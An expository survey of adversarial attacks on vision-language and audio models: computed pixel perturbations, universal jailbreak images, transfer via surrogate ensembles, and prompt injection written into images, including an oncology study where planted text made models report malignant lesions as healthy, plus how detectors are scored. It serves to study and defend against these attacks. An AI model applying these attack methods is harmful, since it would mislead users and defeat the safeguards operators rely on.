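# Adversarial attacks on multimodal models that detectors do not reliably catch

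## How multimodal models take in images and sound, and what a detector must decide

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Many current systems also accept sound and video. The most widely studied type is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and invoices, and operate a computer from screenshots. Each kind of input also gives people a way to manipulate the model. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make a model behave as they want. Such inputs predate VLMs. In 2014, according to NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, researchers changed the pixels of quite different pictures by amounts too small for a human to notice, and an image classifier labelled all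 of them as ostriches.

To stop such inputs, developers often add a detector, any procedure that labels an input as an attack or harmless before the system releases an answer. How well a detector can work depends on how the model takes in its inputs, what the attacker wants and can access, and which question the detector's builders designed it to answer.

### From pixels to an answer

NVIDIA traces how PaliGemma 2, an open VLM, processes a photograph of a red traffic light with the fixed question "should I stop or go?" The photograph starts as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Software resizes the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, a size the model accepts, which leaves about 150,000 numbers. It then cuts the grid into small square patches that do not overlap.

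The vision encoder, a neural network, turns the patches into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that the model uses to represent a piece of its input. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current family of open models that uses patches 16 pixels wide and, in most of the larger versions, an encoder with 550 million parameters.

A language model cannot use these embeddings directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. A projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as the token vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind the LLaVA model, did this with a single trainable matrix. Qwen2-VL, a later model, uses a small neural network that also merges neighbouring patches into one vector, as *Event-Priori-Based Vision-Language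 Model for Efficient Visual Understanding* (2025) describes. The projected image vectors come before the question's vectors in a single sequence, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes formally. The language model uses this sequence to compute a score for every token that could come next. In the traffic light example, "stop" scored highest and was the model's one-word answer.

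Because the image and question share a sequence, anything in the picture can influence the answer much as the words of the question do. A traditional classifier would have only two classes here, "stop" and "go", but a VLM can answer with any token in its vocabulary. NVIDIA was able to alter the photograph so that the model answered "eject".

The photograph loses much of its detail on the way to the language model. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 caps an image at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. According to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*, the closed Gemini models use 258 tokens for a small image and cut a larger one into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, each of which uses 258 tokens. An attack has to survive this reduction to reach the language model.

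Some models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies them by one large matrix, which puts them straight into the language model's embedding space. A detector that inspects an encoder's output would have nothing to inspect in such a model.

Multimodal models process sound much as they process images. The model in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An audio encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound. The same model takes in video as a series of sampled frames, which pass through the vision encoder as photographs do, with timestamps written as text between them.

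### Why an image gives an attacker more room than text

Each text token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, each with its own vector, and every position in a written prompt holds one of those vectors. But an image vector can take any value that the encoder and projector can produce, including values that correspond to no word, and it changes gradually as the pixels change.

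Attackers exploit that gradual change. Someone who holds the model's weights can compute a gradient with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to make the desired answer more likely. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels at once and repeats the calculation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, explains that this does not work directly on text because it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences and because a discrete word has no gradient. Text attackers mostly have to search through substitutions.

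An experiment by Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, put the two side by side. Their main target was MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM that represents a 224-by-224 image with 32 tokens. By their count such an image can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10^128 combinations. That comparison probably flatters the image, since a great many of those pictures would look alike to the encoder. The experimental results are better evidence. The researchers optimised four images, which differed in how far the pixel values could move, and one 32-token text for the same goal, and paired each with 40 harmful requests. The table shows the least and the most restricted of the four images:

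| Input placed before the request | Disinformation | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Optimised image, any pixel values | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| Optimised image, each value within 16 steps (of 255) of the original | 58.9% | 80.0% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 68.9% | 24.0% |

*Share of sampled answers in which MiniGPT-4 produced the harmful content, from Qi and colleagues.*

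The text search used about 12 times as much computation and still did worse than the unrestricted image. On violence and crime, it did worse than no attack. On disinformation, however, the text did better than the image whose pixels could change only slightly. Qi and colleagues warn that better search methods for text might narrow the gap, so their result supports a practical advantage for images but does not prove that images will always have one.

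Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, adds to the imbalance because it is commonly strongest for text, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that a safety-trained language model becomes markedly less safe once developers attach a vision encoder, and that a blank image can make it answer a prompt it would refuse as text alone. The paper also reports that models with a larger modality gap, the separation between a model's image and text embeddings, answered harmful prompts more often. This is only a correlation, but one plausible reading is that a model learns to refuse inputs in the region of the embedding space that text occupies, and image embeddings fall outside it.

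*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) gathers related findings, including successful attacks that write the harmful request inside an image and a study in which safety fine-tuning on text alone was not enough for vision-language models. Much of this work concerns models built from a finished language model and a separate encoder. Qwen Team instead mixed text, images and sound from an early stage of training. It is unclear whether the older measurements apply unchanged to such models, or whether joint training has removed the problem.

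### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, organizes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in a similar way. Jain and colleagues sort attacks on multimodal models into four families by goal. One family, the poisoning of training data, begins before the model is finished, while the other three act on a model in use.

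The attacker may only want the model to give a wrong description. The user asks an innocent question and gets a false answer, such as that a red light is green, which breaks no safety rule. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an image to help get an answer to a request that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting an instruction in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an attached picture, and the model follows it. Jain and colleagues describe altered images that made a model call a calendar tool when the user had not asked for it.

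Real attacks can combine these aims. For example, a pixel change that corrupts the model's perception can also enable a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues classify each study by its main goal. Of the 65 studies they tabulate in full, 20 cover attacks meant to cause wrong outputs, 21 cover jailbreaks and 14 cover attacks meant to control the model's behaviour. Images or video are involved in 58 of the 65 studies and sound in only nine, so there is much less evidence for claims about audio.

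Attackers' knowledge of the target varies just as widely. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. This is ordinary for open models such as Gemma 4, whose weights Google DeepMind publishes for anyone to download. A grey-box attacker has partial access, knowing one component, typically a public vision encoder that a company has built into an otherwise closed product. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read answers, or compute the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and try the result on the real target. Of the 65 studies, 36 use black-box conditions, 16 use white-box, four use grey-box, and nine mix several levels.

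How much of the input an attacker controls is separate from how much they know about the model. A user attempting a jailbreak chooses the whole image and question, while an attacker who has placed an image on a web page controls only that image. In NVIDIA's example of a banner ad in a browser window, the advertiser controls the pixels in one rectangle of the screenshot that an AI agent reads. The advertiser may still know the model perfectly if the agent runs on open weights.

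### Three questions under one name

Detectors differ in what they must decide. Some check whether anyone has tampered with the input by looking for statistical traces in the pixels or embeddings, regardless of what the picture shows. Others check whether the request is harmful by comparing its meaning with a policy, and do not consider the state of the pixels. A third group checks whether the content contains an instruction that the user did not give. The image alone is not enough to decide this, so the detector also needs information about who supplied each part of the input. For example, "Send this to accounts" is a normal order when the user types it but a possible attack when it appears in a scanned invoice.

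The correct answers differ from case to case:

| Input | Tampered with? | Harmful request? | Instruction not from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light with computed pixel changes, so that red reads as green | Yes | No | No |
| Clean picture in which the user has written out a forbidden request | No | Yes | No |
| Screenshot of a web page with a planted order to forward the user's files | No | Not on its face | Yes |
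| Image optimised to weaken refusals, next to a forbidden request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holiday photograph with a colour filter and heavy compression | Altered, but not by an attacker | No | No |

A harm classifier that passes the altered traffic light is working as designed, because the question beside the picture is harmless. So is a tampering detector that passes the written-out request, because nobody has altered the pixels. If researchers run a single detector on all of these inputs, it will score poorly, and they can't tell from the score alone whether the detector is bad at its own task or was tested on inputs it wasn't built to catch.

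Even a detector that checks for the right thing can miss an attack if it examines the image and the text separately. Jain and colleagues point out that an image and a text may each look innocuous and become harmful only in combination, so an image filter and a text filter can both classify their inputs correctly and still let the attack through.

### How studies score detectors and attacks

As an invented example, suppose a detector gives each of 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs a suspicion score of high, middle or low. Without a detector, 60 of the attacks would succeed against the model.

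| Suspicion score | Attacks | Of these, successful without a detector | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 36 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Low | 10 | 9 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 |

If the operator blocks only high scores, the detector catches 70 of the 100 attacks, so its true positive rate (the share of attacks it flags) is 70%. It also flags five of the 100 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 70 out of 75, or 93%. Blocking middle scores too raises the true positive rate to 90%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 20% and lowers precision to 82% (90 out of 110). Precision falls steeply when attacks are a small share of inputs, as they are in ordinary traffic.

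AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs in the table form 10,000 pairs. The attack scores higher in 8,250 of them and ties in 1,450, so the AUROC is (8,250 + 725) / 10,000, or about 0.90. Even at that value, the operator of this detector has to choose between missing 30 attacks in 100 and turning away 20 harmless inputs in 100.

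The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Without a detector, it is 60% in the example. When a detector is present, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it is not flagged and a separate model judges the answer harmful. By that rule, blocking high scores leaves 15 + 9 = 24 successes, and blocking middle scores as well leaves nine. So the stricter reading of "30 attacks missed" and the ASR of 24% describe the same detector at the same setting, but neither figure can be calculated from the other alone.

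An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and on who judges the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition as

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

where n is the number of harmful goals, qᵢ is one goal, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, K is the number of attempts allowed, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for success. The bracket counts as 1 if any attempt passes, so more attempts can only help. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, which reaches about 60% at 90 attempts although the attack has not improved.

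The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend more on the judge that scores the answers than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three open language models, with text only. One method translates requests into languages with little training data. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 of its 150 attempts (96.0%). A second judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were, counted four (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one target model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword judge was plainly too lenient there, but no judge was the strictest for every attack. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the language model judge counted 37.3% of attempts as successes, while a third judge, a trained classifier,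 counted none.

ASRs from different studies are therefore comparable only if the goals, the judge and the number of attempts match. Even then, the judge's errors may favour one attack over another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of attacks that append nonsense characters to a request. These may produce rambling, invented answers, which common judges tend to misclassify as real compliance.

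## Small pixel changes computed to mislead a model

NVIDIA's altered traffic light is an example of an attack in which software calculates a separate small change for every pixel. The goal the attacker sets and the models the software can use in the calculation largely determine which models the image will fool and what it can make them output.

### The calculation

The attacker starts from an ordinary picture x and looks for a picture x′ that is almost the same but makes the model err. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, give the standard statement of the problem:

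maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The perturbation budget ε limits how much x′ may differ from x. Studies of VLMs usually apply it to the largest change in any single pixel value. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer replaces y with that answer and minimises the loss instead.

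Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this in small steps. For an attacker with a particular answer in mind, each step is

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ − α · sign(∇L(x′ₜ)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then brings any stray value back within the budget and the range that an image file can hold. The software repeats the step until the model gives the answer the attacker wants or the attacker stops the run.

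A common budget is ε = 16/255. The fraction comes from rescaling the usual 0 to 255 range to run from 0 to 1, so it means 16 steps on the original scale, about 6% of the range. Take a pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200. Under this budget its red can end anywhere from 104 to 136, its green from 48 to 80 and its blue from 184 to 216. If a step would take the red to 103, the projection returns it to 104. That leaves 33 possible values per colour and 35,937 possible colours for this one pixel, all of them fairly close to the original. (Printed patches work the other way round, with unlimited changes inside one small region.)

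These changes take little computation. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 in either direction, over 50 steps of 1/255. That is enough steps for a value to cross its permitted range three times. One image took about 45 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor.

### What the attacker aims for

The loss can express quite different goals. In a forced-output attack, the attacker writes down the answer the model should give and makes that answer as probable as possible. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used a loss that amounts to

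L(image) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(yₙ | qₙ, image)

where qₙ is a harmful request, yₙ is the answer the attacker wants to it, and pₘ is the probability that model m assigns to that answer. The sums run over all the requests and all the models under attack. In one of their data sets every wanted answer begins with "Sure". The wanted answer need not be a sentence, though. Qian and Kang, who attacked shopping agents, used the screen coordinates of the product they wanted the agent to click. A forced-output attack needs gradients from the whole model, including its language part.

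Embedding matching needs only vision encoders. The attacker picks a second, target picture and changes the first until an encoder gives both nearly the same embedding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, build their attack on a loss whose main part is

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · [1 − cos(fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(x_target))]

where fᵢ is one encoder's embedding and wᵢ the weight given to that encoder. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so the loss falls towards zero as x′ comes to resemble the target picture in every encoder at once. A model that receives x′ then describes the target. In one of their examples a photograph of a pizza produced descriptions of elephants. No question enters the calculation, and the researchers found that four different wordings of the request for a description changed the success rate by at most three percentage points. The method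 has an obvious limit in that it can only convey what a picture can show.

A forced-output image, by contrast, may work for the question it was computed with and fail for a slightly different one. Attackers deal with this by computing a universal image, which works with many questions. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) drew one of 60 harmless questions at random at each of 2,000 steps, so the image had to push the model towards the same phrase whichever question was drawn. The optimised images of Qi and colleagues, which detector studies call VAJM, were also universal, since each made MiniGPT-4 less likely to refuse requests that were not used in the optimisation. UMK, another attack that detector studies use, optimises a string of text along with the image.

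### Carrying an attack to another model

An attacker who cannot get the target model's weights has to compute the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Niu and colleagues compare crafting such an image to training a neural network. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the image to the parameters and the target to the test data. Plain PGD tends to overfit, finding an image that exploits peculiarities of the surrogate and stops working when the model changes slightly. Attackers counter this with methods similar to those used against overfitting in training. They smooth the gradient over successive steps (momentum), randomly resize and pad the image before each step, or look for images that still work when altered slightly.

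Using a surrogate that shares parts with the target should also help. Many VLMs contain CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or a close relative of it. If the target and surrogate share an encoder, the altered picture produces the same embeddings in both. An attacker who does not know the target's encoder can optimise against several surrogates at once (an ensemble), so that the attack has to exploit something they have in common.

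Qian and Kang tested both ideas on agents that shop from screenshots. Each of their 200 scenarios showed a cheap product and an expensive one, and the user wanted the cheap one. The attacker, a merchant, could alter only the photograph of the expensive product. One part of the loss pushed the agent to click that product, and the other pulled the product's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap household items. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the expensive product.

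When the attacker had full access to the agent's model, the attack succeeded in 82% of scenarios. The same agent picked the expensive product in 4% of scenarios without an attack and in 7% when the researchers added random noise of the same size. So the computed direction of the pixel changes mattered far more than the fact that pixels had changed.

Results on GPT-4o depended heavily on the surrogates. Images computed on Qwen-VL alone fooled it in 13% of scenarios and images computed on LLaVA-1.6 alone in 16%, both below the 19% achieved by simply writing "Best Deal" over the product. Images computed on both models together reached 41%, and adding two more surrogates added only four points. Success rates followed the same pattern on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rising from 11% to 39%, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rising from 9% to 35%.

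The researchers also tried the attack on different vision encoders:

| Encoder in the target | ASR |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

*Success of the shopping attack by vision encoder, from Qian and Kang.*

They call this probe preliminary. Its result is consistent with the idea that a shared encoder accounts for much of the attack's effect, although nearly half of the effect remained even on the least similar encoder. The merchant in the study also computes the pixel changes using the layout of the screenshot in which the photograph will appear, which a real merchant would not usually have. The agents made a single click rather than completing a purchase, and the closed models were versions from 2024.

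### Newer closed models

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack, VISTA, is designed around a weakness of ensembles. A surrogate's gradient shows which parts of the picture matter to the surrogate, but the target may rely on other parts. VISTA therefore covers one small square of the picture after another in grey and asks a VLM what it sees. It also asks whether the attacker's chosen subject is present, then tries to prompt the model into saying that it is. VISTA gives the largest share of the pixel budget to the squares that change the answers most when covered. The rest of the attack is embedding matching against eight open encoders.

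In one version, an open model (Qwen3-VL) answers these probing questions, and the attacker never contacts the closed model before the final test. In the other, the closed model answers them, which requires 121 queries and costs roughly 15 to 21 US cents per picture. The table compares both versions with two earlier embedding-matching attacks that the researchers reran on 100 pairs of pictures.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
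|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, probing an open model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, probing the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| The last attack with ε = 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| The last attack with ε = 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

*ASR at ε = 16/255 except in the last two rows, from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy.*

The new method, VISTA, adds little on GPT-5 and Gemini. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the older attacks already succeeded most of the time. On Claude the difference is large and comes from the probing. Without probing, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19%. The advantage also disappears at smaller budgets, where no method succeeded more than 5% of the time on Claude.

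The researchers measured success by asking the target model to describe both the altered picture and the attacker's target picture, then having a language model score how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as success. With a threshold of 0.5, the last attack's success rate falls to 69% on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude. At 0.8, it falls to 28%, 29% and 7%. The 0.3 threshold seems to capture whether an answer is broadly about the wrong picture, since three people who judged 300 answers from the version that probes an open model agreed closely with it, accepting 77.7% where the automatic score accepted 79.3%. Details transfer much less well. When VISTA probed GPT-5 itself, 91% of the descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target picture, but only 22% contained all three.

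The researchers also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand through the three companies' ordinary web pages and report that 92% succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the same attack's 79% average in the main test, and the controlled figures are safer to use.

These attacks make a model misidentify what an image shows. This can cause harm if a system moderates content or acts on camera images, but it gives the attacker much less control than making the model print a sentence of their choice.

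### Disturbing an answer and steering it

To measure that distance, Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, including a web address, a false claim about an election and a request for the user's card number. For each phrase, they computed universal images on groups of two, three and four open VLMs. These images look like abstract noise, so they used a ready-made network from an earlier attack (AnyAttack) to turn each one into faint noise that they could add to a normal picture, within a budget of 16/255. They added the noise to seven pictures, asked 15 harmless questions about each, and compared the answers with those for the clean pictures, producing 6,615 pairs of answers.

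| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly different from the answer to the clean picture | about 4,390 | 66.4% |
| Any trace of the attacker's target | 50 | 0.756% |
| Target phrase or something of the same kind | 19 | 0.287% |
| Target phrase word for word | 2 | 0.030% |

*From Liu and Lao; the first count is calculated from their percentages.*

In both cases where a model reproduced the attacker's text word for word, the text was the web address and the model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the case Liu and Lao describe, the model was given a screenshot of Python code and asked for all the text in it. It described a web browser and printed the address. In a similar partial success, a model asked about a scanned shipping bill invented an account number and bank details, while the attacker had wanted it to request a card number. Injection seems to work only when text like the attacker's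 would already fit the picture and the question.

The averages combine very different results across models. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, never changed its answer. Among the other three models, more than 99% of answers changed and about 1.1% contained some trace of the target. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may be immune because it compresses an image into 32 vectors, and that such a bottleneck could serve as a defence. That looks premature, because MiniGPT-4 also represents an image with 32 tokens, and Qi and colleagues weakened its refusals with pixel changes of the same size. Liu and Lao also suggest that the ready-made second network discards whatever would have affected BLIP-2. This explanation is at least as plausible, and they did not run the experiment that would distinguish between the two.

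The second network also limits the main result. Liu and Lao assembled their pipeline from existing parts, and its last stage was not designed to carry a phrase. They cite earlier work in which researchers optimised the final picture directly against the model under attack and forced chosen outputs at rates of 80% or more. Liu and Lao's figures therefore show how poorly one convenient method delivers a message, and don't set an upper limit on what a white-box attacker can do. The figures also provide little evidence about transfer, because the images were tested on the same models used to compute them. In their one check on a closed model, Liu and Lao uploaded their strongest example to GPT-4o, which mentioned "distortion / artifacts", read the code correctly and did not print the address, but they kept no transcript.

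The measurements also have weaknesses. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether each answer contained the target. The paper says this judge was calibrated against a "human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7. The two agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this shows only that two AI models classified the answers similarly. And because the comparison is with the clean picture, some answers may have changed simply in response to noise. A control like Qian and Kang's random-noise test would settle this.

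Even so, the distinction matters for reading other studies, because this attack would have scored about 66% on a benchmark that counts any changed answer as a success and almost zero on one that requires the attacker's words.

### Why some images transfer and others do not

An earlier, harsher test found that jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models. Schaeffer and colleagues computed universal jailbreak images on more than 40 open VLMs, trying every combination they could think of to encourage transfer. The images always worked on the models they were computed on, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on other models. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no difference, nor did whether the target had undergone safety training. Images computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and no others.

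Some transfer occurred, but only between near-copies. When two models started from identical parts and differed only in extra training data, the image raised the harmfulness score of the second model's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training on the same data made the effect fade. Attacks computed on an ensemble of eight near-copies did break most of the remaining ones, but someone attacking a closed product would rarely have that many near-copies of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they failed to find transferable attacks and do not claim that none exist.

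Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model computes its output as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is the vector that converts this representation into the output. A second model can compute the same function with a rotated representation if its output vector is rotated to match. If the attacker changes the input x, both models make the same error because they compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds a shift δ to the internal representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, these two changes are almost unrelated. The attack is as likely to move the second model's output in the opposite direction to the first's as in the same direction, and the average size of its effect,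 relative to the effect on the first model, is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of dimensions, or 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions.

On this account, jailbreak text can transfer between language models because they all take text as input. An image, however, enters a typical VLM through an encoder and a projector, as a shift in internal vectors that each model arranges in its own way. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this account. Text suffixes computed on two VLMs sometimes worked on every request put to another VLM, but they failed completely on other VLMs. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the models arranged their projected image vectors in very similar ways.

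The proof describes an idealised case, and real models do not differ by random rotations. Pixels are also an input that all the models share, so the theory still has to account for VISTA working on closed models at all. One possible explanation, which goes beyond what Gupta and colleagues show, is that an embedding-matching image imitates a natural photograph in several encoders at once, and every VLM has learned to describe natural photographs, however it arranges its vectors. A forced-output image can instead rely on quirks of one language model's weights, which differ between models. The shopping attack combines the two approaches, since it pulled the embedding towards cheap goods while also forcing a click, and it only had to change a choice between two products. None of these studies compares how well both objectives transfer to the same closed models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.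 If it is right, the attacks most likely to transfer to a closed product are those that make it misperceive the image's content.

### What the changes leave in the picture

These attacks all add noise that no camera produced. PGD moves each value up or down by a fixed step, so many changes end up near the budget's limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show this in a picture of a butterfly that models describe as a train. The changes cluster around +15 and −15, with a limit of 16, and follow the outlines of the wings and petals.

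That pattern is probably less regular across their whole collection. They report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps. Liu and Lao's images, at 25.2 decibels, correspond to about 14 steps. In any case, a researcher can see the clustering only by subtracting the original picture. A detector does not have the original, so it has to estimate it, and fine texture such as fur or gravel can resemble the added noise.

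A second trace is that the effect is fragile. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy processed 50 of their altered pictures in several common ways before sending them to the model:

| Treatment | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
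| Pixel averaging | 62% | 56% |

Each picture accounts for two percentage points here, so the differences among the JPEG and resizing results are not meaningful. The drop under noise and smoothing is real, and a detector could make use of it. The detector could have the model describe a picture before and after smoothing and flag it if the descriptions disagree, since a harmless photograph should keep its meaning when slightly blurred. On GPT-5, averaging reduced the number of successful attack pictures from 47 to 28. Such a detector would therefore miss more than half of the working attacks, even though the attackers had not designed them to evade it. The researchers did not repeat the test on Claude or Gemini. In the shopping study, blurring reduced attack success only from 82% to 68%, and it lowered the share of correct purchases on clean screenshots from 96% to 92%.

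A detector could also check the embedding, if altered pictures have embeddings unlike those of ordinary pictures. That may be true of forced-output images, which don't have to resemble anything. It is probably not true of embedding matching, where the attacker steers the image's embedding towards that of a real photograph. Qian and Kang suspect that this is why using an encoder hardened against adversarial noise only reduced their attack's success rate from 82% to 58%. The altered product photograph still had the embedding of a plausible product, but a cheaper-looking one. To find anything wrong with it, a detector would have to notice that the embedding doesn't match what the pixels show.

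## Instructions and disguised requests placed inside images

An attacker who cannot compute pixel changes can use a typographic attack, which places a misleading word on an object or over an image, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. The model then identifies the object by the word. The attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the target model.

Hardening an encoder against computed noise does not stop misleading text in an image from fooling it, and may make it more vulnerable. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on several kinds of misleading picture, including 1,000 photographs of objects with wrong labels stuck to them. Noise-hardened versions of CLIP recognised only 31.6% of these objects, which the researchers report was worse than ordinary CLIP. They think CLIP's encoder gives too much weight to local detail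 such as lettering and too little to the whole scene. That would make sense for an encoder trained on captions, which often repeat the words in a picture.

VLMs follow instructions, so text in an image can direct what they do, as well as make them misname something. Third parties can use such text for prompt injection, and users can use it for jailbreaks.

### Planted text in medical images

Prompt injection exploits the way applications assemble their inputs. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, explains that applications put the developer's instructions and outsiders' material into one context with no reliable boundary between them. In a VLM, that context includes the image. The model can read text in the image, and nothing reliably marks that text as content to describe rather than an instruction to follow. Jain and colleagues call this cross-modal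 prompt injection when the instruction arrives in a picture or a recording.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) reports the best-known measurement. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed malignant lesions, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, and planted an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They typed the instruction beside the question, wrote it into the image itself, or wrote it into another image that the model saw first. Instructions inside images appeared in large clear letters, in small letters, or in dark grey on near-black. A physician decided whether each answer missed the lesion.

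| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed with a planted instruction | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

*From Clusmann and colleagues, who made 594 attacks in all.*

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the difference between the miss rates with and without the attack, not the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-4o missed nearly 90% of lesions under attack, but its ASR is 67% because it missed 22% without one. For Claude 3 Opus, the rounded miss rates differ by 35 points, although its ASR is 33%. This definition is stricter than the one most jailbreak studies use, and it is sensible for a task that the models often fail even without an attack.

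The text's visibility to people did not reliably predict its effect. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed small and faint letters about as often as large, clear ones. With faint letters, the lesion miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since Claude 3 Opus missed more than 14% of lesions with no attack, it probably could not read the faint text, a failure that can be mistaken for resistance to the attack. An instruction in an earlier image did less damage than one in the scan itself.

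Clusmann and colleagues also tested two simple defences. They added a sentence reminding the model of its ethical duties, and had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content and correct the first answer. The reminder cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Neither defence, alone or combined, helped the other three models. The second copy was at a disadvantage because it read the same image, and therefore the same instruction.

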